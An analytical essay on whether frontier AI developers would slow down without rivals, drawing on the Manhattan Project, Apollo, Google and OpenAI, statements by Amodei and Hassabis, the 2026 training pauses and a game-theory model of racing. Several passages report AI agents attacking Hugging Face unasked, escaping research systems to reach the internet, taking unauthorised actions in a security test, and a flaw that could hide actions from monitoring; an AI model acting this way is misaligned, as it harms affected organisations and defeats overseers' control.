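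Two of the people who stayed gave less flattering explanations. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, a 1981 interview, the physicist Richard Feynman says that he started the work because of the German danger, then forgot that reason and did not think to reconsider when Germany was defeated. He calls this immoral and adds, "I simply didn't think, okay?" Robert Wilson, who ran the research division, says in *The Day After Trinity* that he could not understand why he had not walked away. He says that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that he knew of nobody who had done it.

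Wilson did not know Rotblat's reasons because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had forbidden Rotblat to discuss them. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. If he had been free to explain, a few others might have thought about leaving too.

Some of the Manhattan Project's scientists did discuss whether to go on. In the museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, from 1982, Wilson describes a meeting that he called in early 1945, when victory in Europe was already likely. Oppenheimer warned him not to hold it, then came and dominated it. He argued that the United Nations, which was to hold its founding conference in San Francisco in April, should not plan the peace without knowing about the bomb. Those present suspected that the army would keep an untested bomb secret, so they agreed to finish it and demonstrate it. This gave the project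 a new deadline as its old rival was being defeated. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, before the bomb had been tested, but nobody slowed down after that date either. Wilson later regarded the argument as a rationalisation.

Japan was an enemy but hardly a competitor in building the bomb, so the war with Japan gave a reason for speed that was more about the harm of delay than about winning a race. Each extra month of fighting killed people whom an earlier bomb might have saved. Nielsen recounts that someone asked the physicist John Wheeler, whose brother died fighting in Italy in 1944, whether the project should have ended with the Nazi threat. Wheeler said he regretted that they had not built the bomb faster.

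Rivalry with the Soviet Union also motivated the people in charge. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat admits that he may not have the exact words. Groves also wrote in April 1945 that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Makhijani found some support for this in the records of a committee that discussed in May 1943 where to use the first bomb. The committee preferred a Japanese fleet in the Pacific, partly because the Germans would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode than the Japanese would. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, was amazed when he heard about this fifty years later. For Groves, Germany's defeat may therefore have removed only one of several enemies.

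Officials also had to justify what they had already spent. In March 1945, James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". A War Department official had joked that Congress would then investigate nothing else. Makhijani concludes that by late 1944 the project had a momentum of its own. Fear of blame for waste would push a developer to finish even without a rival, and that fear grows as the developer spends more.

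All these explanations predict that the project would continue, so we cannot tell how much each one mattered. Groves and Byrnes had enough reasons to continue without the scientists' curiosity. The scientists are better evidence of curiosity's role, since many of them joined only because of Germany and did not reconsider when Germany was no longer a competitor. But they gave their accounts decades later, and some were ashamed of what they had done.

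The work did slow after Japan surrendered. Many scientists returned to their universities, and the United States had only nine bombs in 1946, according to a count by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen (2010) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The number rose to about 170 in 1949, after the Cold War had set in. The lull suggests that having an enemy mattered, though by then the scientists had also found out whether the bomb would work.

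### NASA after the Moon landing

NASA's rival was the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into space in April 1961. The following month, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out. In a private White House meeting, recorded in November 1962, he told NASA's administrator, James Webb, that the money made sense only as a way to beat the Russians, because "I'm not that interested in space."

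The race ended on 20 July 1969, when Apollo 11 landed. The huge rocket that the Soviet Union was developing for its own Moon landing had already failed twice that year. If NASA's budget had depended on the race alone, it should have held up until about the time of the landing and fallen afterwards, but the Office of Management and Budget's *Historical Tables* show a different pattern.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending |
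|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.7bn | 0.8% |
| 1966 | $5.9bn | 4.4% |
| 1969 | $4.3bn | 2.3% |
| 1970 | $3.8bn | 1.9% |
| 1975 | $3.3bn | 1.0% |

After adjusting for consumer prices, NASA's spending fell by 37% between fiscal years 1966 and 1969 and by another 48% between 1969 and 1975. Fiscal year 1969 ended three weeks before the first Moon landing, so more than half of the total fall came while the Soviet Union was still officially competing.

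Some of this early fall came from the end of construction, as in the Manhattan Project. By 1966, NASA had paid for most of its launch sites and test stands and much of its rocket development. The Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes were also competing for money. The Soviet Union may also have seemed less frightening even before it lost the race. Between March 1965 and November 1966, American astronauts flew ten Gemini missions, while the Soviet Union flew only one crew, just before the first Gemini mission.

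The rate of flights fits better with the idea that the race drove the program. NASA launched four crewed Apollo missions in 1969, one in 1970 and two in each of the next two years. An explosion aboard Apollo 13 in April 1970 explains part of the gap, because NASA had to find the fault and redesign the spacecraft. But NASA also cancelled three planned landings that year, and it had decided in August 1968 to build no Saturn V rockets beyond the 15 on order. No American has walked on the Moon since December 1972.

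NASA's staff wanted to keep going. In September 1969, a group advising President Nixon proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle and a landing on Mars, possibly in the 1980s. Nixon replied the following March that space spending had to take its place among other national priorities, and in 1972 he approved only the shuttle. The engineers were probably as keen on Mars in 1970 as they had been on the Moon in 1962, but their enthusiasm could not determine how fast the work went because it depended on government funding.

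Apollo is the clearest case of speed depending on a rival, and Kennedy's remark shows that this was by design. It may be a poor guide to how a company would behave, though. The Moon had no paying customers, so once the government lost interest, nobody else had a reason to fund the flights. The landing also ended the competition and achieved the goal on the same day, whereas a developer that had beaten every rival might still have AGI left to build.

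### Google and DeepMind before ChatGPT

Google, by contrast, gained a rival. Until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, other laboratories competed with Google in research, but none had a chatbot that threatened its search business. Google's behaviour before and after the release gives some idea of how a dominant company acts without an urgent commercial rival.

Google developed language models quickly even before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. In January 2020, Google described a chatbot called Meena with 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under the same parent company, later trained Gopher, with 280 billion, and by April 2022 Google had PaLM, with 540 billion. Parameters are a crude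 measure of progress, and OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out in 2020 with 175 billion, probably spurred some of this work.

Google released the models much more slowly. It declined to offer a public demonstration of Meena, citing unsolved problems with safety and bias. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, published a paper about it a year later and never opened the model to the public. Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, but only began letting small groups try it through an app in August 2022.

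This changed within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March, using a smaller version of LaMDA. LaMDA had therefore taken 22 months to go from unveiling to public product, and most of those months came before ChatGPT. Google put its next model, PaLM 2, into Bard on the day it announced the model. In April 2023, it also merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, so ChatGPT affected how Google organised development as well.

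Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told the *Guardian* in 2025 that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer and he would have done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and "maybe cured cancer or something like that". The remark could be hindsight from someone whose company had lost the initiative. But it fits VandeHei's account of what Hassabis originally expected, and Hassabis had told *Time* in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, that he did not favour "moving fast and breaking things".

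Hassabis was talking about when to release AI and what to use it for, and he did not say he would have developed it more slowly. Someone who wants AI to cure cancer needs it to be very capable. DeepMind also released some of its work. It published AlphaFold's method and code in July 2021 and soon afterwards gave away hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures. It had a rival even then, because an academic group published a similar method on the same day.

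Google also had reasons for caution unrelated to the absence of a rival. One was the replacement effect, since a chatbot could take business from its search engine. A mistake would also harm Google more than it would harm a small company. Nielsen recalls that Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, rapidly learned from its users to produce racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a startup because of the risk to its reputation. Bard later made a factual error in its first advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

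Google also learned from ChatGPT that a great many people wanted to talk to a chatbot even if it was often wrong, which nobody had known until then. This might have led Google to speed up even if OpenAI had then closed. A lone developer would have to release something itself to discover the demand, and would be in less of a hurry to do so.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Meena and LaMDA, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release their chatbot, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. They founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

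### OpenAI between GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI seemed to lead the field from the release of GPT-3 in June 2020 until well after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. GPT-3 was the most capable language model that outsiders could use. But DeepMind finished training Gopher about seven months after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, and Gopher beat GPT-3 on most of the tests for which both had results. Outsiders learned this only a year later, so OpenAI could not have known how far ahead it really was.

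OpenAI released both GPT-3 and GPT-4 slowly. It offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, with a waiting list until November 2021. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on 14 March 2023. The company said it had spent more than six of those months making the model safer, and that more than 50 outside experts had looked for dangerous behaviour. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content.

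Caution explains only part of the wait. The same work made GPT-4 a better product, as OpenAI also found it 40% more likely to give factual answers. A company with no concern for safety might therefore have spent some of that time in the same way. The public also got access to GPT-4 before the seven months were over. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had been using it in its Bing search engine since 7 February, although it did not say so until March.

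OpenAI did not slow development while it tested. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. That is nearly 70 times the 3 × 10²³ reported in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which came about two years earlier. In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time". OpenAI may have felt less pressure because it was ahead, but it was also short of chips and still adding features to GPT-4.

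While it was still testing GPT-4, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. The *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that some executives had worried that other companies would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. OpenAI therefore took seven months over GPT-4 but only a few weeks over ChatGPT, the product it thought a rival might beat. The worry had some basis. Anthropic later disclosed that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had kept it for safety research instead of releasing it.

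OpenAI was thinking about rivals even when its lead was greatest. Its technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and training methods, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. The period is therefore a poor example of development without competition, but a fair example of development with a comfortable lead. OpenAI had no such lead during the months in 2026 when it paused training, because other companies were close behind it.

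The company also gave reasons for speed that would hold without a rival. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), Altman argued that releasing a series of gradually better systems gives people time to adapt, which a single powerful release would not. He also thought that reaching AGI sooner might be safer, because less unused computing power would have built up for a sudden leap. The first argument favours early release, whereas Hassabis wanted the opposite. A lone developer run by Altman might therefore release its models much sooner than one run by Hassabis, even if both developed them at the same speed. Each man's arguments also suited the business he was running.

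### Development and release in the four cases

| Case | What happened to the rival | Development | Release or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany fell out of the race in 1944–45 | Continued at full speed until the test | The army used the bomb within a month of the test |
| Moon landings | The Soviet Union lost in 1969 | Slowed, though spending had been falling since 1966 | None |
| Google | A rival product appeared in November 2022 | Already fast | Years before ChatGPT, months or days after it |
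| OpenAI | Rivals trailed in public from 2020 to 2023 | Training compute grew nearly 70-fold | Slow for GPT-4, hurried for ChatGPT |

In three of the four cases, development stayed fast while the rival was absent or behind. The exception is NASA, whose funder had said that the race was the reason for the work. At Los Alamos, Google and OpenAI, the people who wanted the work done could continue because someone with a different reason was still paying for it. At Los Alamos that was a government at war, and at Google it was a search business with ample profits.

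Release was more sensitive to competition than development was. Google held back finished chatbots for years while no competitor was pressing it to release them, and OpenAI took longer to release the model that no rival was about to match. Bostrom's reasoning would recommend this pattern of fast development followed by a pause, although neither company was following his advice. The atomic bomb does not fit the pattern, because Los Alamos no longer had a German rival by the time of the test, yet the army used the bomb three weeks later because it was still fighting Japan.

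None of these cases comes close to one in which all rivals are excluded. Los Alamos still had a second enemy after the first was gone. Google and OpenAI each knew that the other was training large models, and either could be overtaken by a company it had never heard of. At best, the cases show what happens when a rival is weak or out of sight, and a developer that is permanently safe from rivals might behave differently.

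The two AI cases are also not independent, and together they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The release of ChatGPT ended Google's period without a commercial rival, and OpenAI released it partly out of fear of rivals like Google.

A different choice of cases could also support a different answer. People remember the bomb and the Moon landings because they succeeded, and easily overlook projects that lapsed after losing a rival. A project can also stop while its rivals continue. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, mostly because of its cost and the noise it would make, although British, French and Soviet competitors were already flying. For a fair test, someone would have to list projects before knowing how they turned out, and include many in which the rival never went away.

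## What developers say and do about slowing down

The leading developers now have close rivals, so we cannot tell from their speed how fast they would go without them. But their leaders have said they would like to go slower, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. If rivals were the main cause of the speed, we would expect developers to want a much slower pace for everyone, and to slow down when they would lose little by it.

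### Davos, January 2026

Hassabis and Amodei discussed AGI at Davos in January 2026, in a session the World Economic Forum transcribed with speech-recognition software. Hassabis still saw a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in one or two years, or a little longer. Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get this right, but that slowing down would require coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished they had five to ten years.

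The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis [Hassabis]", and he was very confident the two of them could work that out.

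Amodei has said that without foreign rivals, he expects the remaining companies to agree on a slower pace. He does not claim that Anthropic would slow down while Google carried on. His statement also leaves out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, although OpenAI is Anthropic's most bitter rival.

In his answer, he was also arguing for a ban on selling advanced chips to China. As long as the sales continue, nobody can check whether he would slow down if they stopped.

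Hassabis had described a different pace earlier in the same conversation. He was pleased that Google DeepMind had recovered the intensity of a startup and was getting used to putting its models into products "more and more quickly". He also said he had spent his whole career on AI because it could be the ultimate tool for science, something he had been obsessed with since childhood. He wanted to go slightly slower, and his own timeline for AGI was already five to ten years. He sounds like someone who would still work hard on AGI if he had no competitors, though perhaps with fewer product launches.

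### The September essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

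However, he did not want to halt or go slowly, and said progress would "still seem fast". He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent that time on alignment. Under Bostrom's rule, a developer would wait about that long if the risk started at 10% and halved every year.

Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he thought studying them would reveal little about the dangers of later ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection does not depend on competition, so if it was his real reason, Anthropic would not have paused in 2023 even without rivals.

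Amodei also has a personal reason to want speed. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On that view, a delay of a year or two does serious harm, so his willingness to wait that long suggests that he takes the risks seriously. The same belief suggests that he would not wait much longer than he thought safety required.

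*Should frontier AI development slow down?*, in The Indian Express, reports that the other leaders mostly agreed with Amodei. Altman wrote the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis supported a slower pace. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, supported bringing in evaluators but added that the industry also needed to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". David Sacks, a technology investor, questioned Amodei's motives.

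Amodei had argued that companies might need an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, before they could limit their pace together. In his second message, on 13 September, Altman wrote that they did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work on shared safety standards. If he is right, the law does not explain why they have not started, though safety standards are easier to agree on than limits on speed.

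Governments gave the companies a better excuse for not slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Neither response would have stopped American companies from limiting their own pace. But Amodei believes any slowdown has to preserve the American lead, so for him the Chinese refusal limits how far a domestic agreement could go.

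The companies have made more progress on evaluators than on speed. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Thezvi welcomes this but writes that the evaluators don't get the full access employees have, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Rivalry makes it harder to carry out even the part of the plan that everyone accepted.

### Promises that depend on other developers

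In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

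A lone developer could never trigger this clause, because there would be no other project to help. The clause also commits OpenAI to stop racing, which is different from going slowly. If OpenAI gave its researchers and chips to the leading project, that project might finish sooner, although with one fewer competitor it could also spend more time on safety. The Charter does imply that OpenAI cared more about AGI being safe than about building it first. OpenAI published it only months after its founders quarreled over who would control the company.

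One could argue that the trigger is now close, since Anthropic has the top model in the Artificial Analysis ranking and its chief executive expects AGI within a few years. But OpenAI itself decides whether Anthropic is close enough to AGI and shares OpenAI's values. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement, OpenAI wrote instead that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common standards.

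Under Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy, the company's commitment to delay a dangerous model depends on having a significant lead over other developers. With no rivals, Anthropic would always have such a lead, so the policy, taken literally, would require it to delay for as long as the danger lasted.

This policy is the clearest written evidence that a developer would go slower without rivals, but it may not constrain Anthropic much. Anthropic itself judges both the danger and its own lead, and it can rewrite the policy, as it did in February 2026. The leading American laboratories are also so closely matched that Anthropic has seldom had a lead it would have to give up.

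OpenAI said in its November statement that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and it did not make this promise conditional on what rivals do. It also proposed limiting how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

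In the same statement, OpenAI calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, for reasons that include scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks. Most of these reasons would apply even if OpenAI had no competitors. Together, the two passages suggest that OpenAI without competitors would keep building until it reached a limit, then wait until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough for the next one. How fast it would go between limits is harder to guess, and OpenAI doesn't say.

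OpenAI proposes to set the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It has published its own progress on this measure even though that information is valuable to competitors. This makes the proposal easier to check than a promise never to lose control, because outsiders could see when a model's score fell below an agreed level, though they would still have to trust OpenAI to stop.

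Amodei has made a similar promise. He wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would discover this or why we should expect it to stop. The promise is also in tension with Amodei's other reasons for rejecting a pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and they might carry on after Anthropic had stopped. The promise would be easier to keep if those states were not competing.

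### Anthropic's "Race to the Top"

In Amodei's account, rivals also give Anthropic a reason to be at the frontier. The idea, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is that Anthropic adopts a careful practice and shows that it can still succeed. The practice attracts customers and staff, and competitors copy it to avoid losing them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it.

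He admits that this works best when Anthropic is the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi is harsher, saying Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which leads others to do both.

With no other developers to influence, Anthropic would lose this reason to have the most capable model, and with it a reason to hurry. The motive therefore fits the definition of a competitive one, even though its purpose is to make rivals safer rather than to beat them. Amodei would still have his original reason for entering the field in 2014, when he was a biologist who thought AI would become the best way to speed up medical research.

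### A wait of 14 days or 90

In November, Amodei proposed a longer wait for everyone than the one Anthropic is adopting alone. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait does not apply to safety research. He wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60–90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period.

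The 60–90 day wait is roughly four to six times as long as the 14-day one, and competition is the obvious explanation. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and waited 60–90 days alone, it could lose two-thirds to all of that lead. Waiting 14 days would lose it at most about a sixth. If everyone had to wait, no company would lose ground to domestic rivals. With no competitors, Anthropic could therefore take the longer wait without risking its lead, although Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and might lengthen it even with competitors.

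The difference adds up over several models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself quickly. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60–90 days total between a year and a year and a half, about the extra time Amodei asked for in September. Both totals probably exaggerate the delay, because Anthropic's staff can keep using the previous model while they wait.

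Häggström finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver should stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi made a related complaint about the scaling policy, arguing that Anthropic should be trying hard to do at least what it wants everyone else to do.

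Even the longer wait, 60–90 days, is short. It is more relevant to a developer without rivals because Amodei chose it for a world in which every American company had to obey the same rule. Competition with China could still have kept the wait short, but if he wanted AGI to arrive in 2040, he would presumably have asked for more than three months between models.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work twice in the second half of 2026.

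| Developer | When | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Some training, including of GPT-6 Astra | About two weeks | Agents had behaved in unintended ways |
| Anthropic | Summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two security incidents |
| OpenAI | September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model gained limited internet access |
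| Anthropic | November to January | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Precaution, with no incident |

(*Pretraining* is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. In *reinforcement learning*, a later stage, it learns by trial and error.)

Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI's September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error. The company then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found ways to reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

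These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that nobody can slow down alone. Each company stopped without waiting for the other, even though its closest rival was within a few months of it. But a company whose agents have escaped also has ordinary reasons to stop. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any company would want to avoid more such incidents. A lone developer would have stopped for the same reasons, and might have taken longer to fix the problems.

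The repairs may have taken more than 11 days. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

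OpenAI says that its 11-day pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. If a company is three months ahead of its rival, 11 days is about an eighth of its lead. That loss matters, and it could be larger if a rival released a model that week, but a leading developer can lose that much time without serious harm to its position.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of what a developer will do by choice. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay did not follow an incident, and that Amodei said the decision was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, and it would be almost half of a three-month lead. He promises to extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Since Anthropic has at best a small lead, this is more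 than its scaling policy seems to demand.

Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 staff, some of them senior leaders, to safety and security, in addition to the dozens of technical staff it had already moved. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has also fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

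Some of this would make sense for a company that cared only about winning. Restricted clusters make it harder for anyone, including a competitor, to steal a model, and Anthropic also wants to protect its algorithmic secrets. Rivals can therefore be a reason to stop and improve security. A lone developer would face less risk from industrial spies, though it would still have to keep the model away from criminals and hostile governments.

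Anthropic's shareholders did not seem to mind either. The company had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest offering on record. When it announced the delay eleven days later, the shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), who cites Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been responding to something else in the essay, such as the prospect of laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals too. But the rise shows little sign of the punishment that developers say anyone who slows down will face.

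### New models after the call to slow down

All the leading companies released new models within weeks of agreeing that the industry should slow down. Hassabis supported Amodei's call, and Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it said that general releases of new frontier models were on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

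This does not prove anyone was insincere. Hassabis said from the start that a slower pace would need coordination, and Google had no agreement on pace to break. A developer would have released a model in November whether it honestly wanted everyone to slow down or only said so.

A company can also hold back a model without slowing down, as Anthropic did in the summer. It did not plan to release an internal model, which it called Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than its best Mythos model. But it was "not slowing development broadly", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), even though in the same report Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

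A month later Amodei called for slower development, and he has since delayed a training run. Anthropic's position changed after months in which AI sped up AI research and agents broke into other companies' systems, though no rival had dropped out. This suggests that developers' speed depends on how dangerous they think AI is, as well as on who else is building it.

Coxon acted sooner, resigning from Anthropic in September. Alberto thinks the resignation helped to make worry about AI mainstream. An employee who thinks the race is wrong can leave it quickly, whereas a chief executive who stops has to answer to investors, staff and customers. But Coxon's departure probably did little to slow the company, since someone else could take over his work. Anthropic gives much the same reason for not stopping on its own.

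### What researchers would prefer

Researchers outside the leading companies have less to gain from saying they would like to slow down. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally.

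Under that assumption, nobody would fall behind competitors by slowing down, which removes the usual excuse for not doing so. About 5% of those who answered chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower". Another 27% preferred the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. About two-thirds therefore wanted AI to advance at least as fast as it already was.

Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of the survey's respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Some of these respondents probably did not want to slow down.

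Most of these researchers do not run AI companies, and the question was about what would be good for humanity, so a researcher who would hurry out of curiosity or ambition might still have answered "somewhat slower". Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. Agents could also do far less at the time of the survey than they can now. Amodei thought then that slowing down made little sense, but he has since changed his mind.

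The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for an international way to slow development, may also have changed their minds. But people who were content with the current speed had no reason to sign, so we can't infer from the petition what share of the signers' colleagues agree. The 2023 survey covers the field much more evenly, but it was conducted when slowing down seemed less urgent.

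## How the pace would change if foreign rivals, or all rivals, were removed

### Whether a lone developer would build AGI

A developer with no rival might decide not to build AGI at all. Many people think holding back would be pointless when there are rivals, because they see the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by building AGI regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing in this form before arguing against it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has modelled the race between states in a similar way and suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development.

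A philosophy teacher disputes this picture in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026. In the argument, *W* is what a developer gains by winning with an AI it can control, *q* is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, and *D* is the harm each side suffers if that happens. Neither side gains or loses anything if neither builds, and each has an even chance of winning if both do.

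The table shows the average result for the first of two developers when *W* is 1 and *D* is 9.

| Who builds | First developer's result at a 5% risk | First developer's result at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first developer | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Only the second developer | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a 5% risk, the first developer does better by building, whether or not the second does. Both therefore build and get −0.45 each, when they would have had 0 if neither had built. At a 20% risk, the first developer should build only if it expects the second to build. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others will turn up.

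One game turns into the other at the risk where building stops paying against a rival who holds back, which is

*q* = *W* / (*W* + *D*)

With these numbers, the threshold is 10%. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, it is 1%. The post quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who thinks rivals will race unless they put the risk "well north of 50%". By this formula, the threshold is that high only if a developer thinks losing control of AI is no worse than winning is good.

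The post is about two sides, and its *W* depends on there being two. The winner uses its AI to take something from the loser, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A lone developer has nobody to take anything from. We can extend the test to cover it by replacing *W* with *N*, a gain that does not require a rival, such as cures, knowledge, profit or a longer life. The lone developer should then build if

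*q* < *N* / (*N* + *D*)

Suppose *D* is still 9. A developer whose *N* is 1 would build at any risk below 10%, just as it would have against a rival who held back. One whose *N* is 0.1 would build only at a risk below about 1.1%. At a 5% risk, removing the rival would therefore stop the second developer but not the first.

Bostrom's simple test, with its limit of 97%, is the same rule measured in years of life. Counting future generations makes *D* enormously larger and lowers the limit to nearly zero.

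According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. To build at a 10% risk, a developer with no competitors would have to think success is at least a ninth as good as a catastrophe is bad. Curiosity alone hardly seems worth that much, but a longer life might be, as one commenter on the post suggested.

The gain *N* also matters when there are two developers, if the cures reach both of them whoever wins. With *W* at 1, *N* at 0.1 and *D* at 9, both would build at a risk below 1.1% and be content with that outcome. Between 1.1% and 10.9% they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and above that in a stag hunt. A lone developer would build only below 1.1%, where two rivals would not want an agreement to stop. "We would stop if the others did" is therefore true of a developer only when the risk is above 1.1%.

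### How much speed the models trace to rivals

All this treats building as a choice between now and never. A lone developer could also wait while safety work lowers the risk, as in Bostrom's rule, so we need to know how much rivals shorten that wait.

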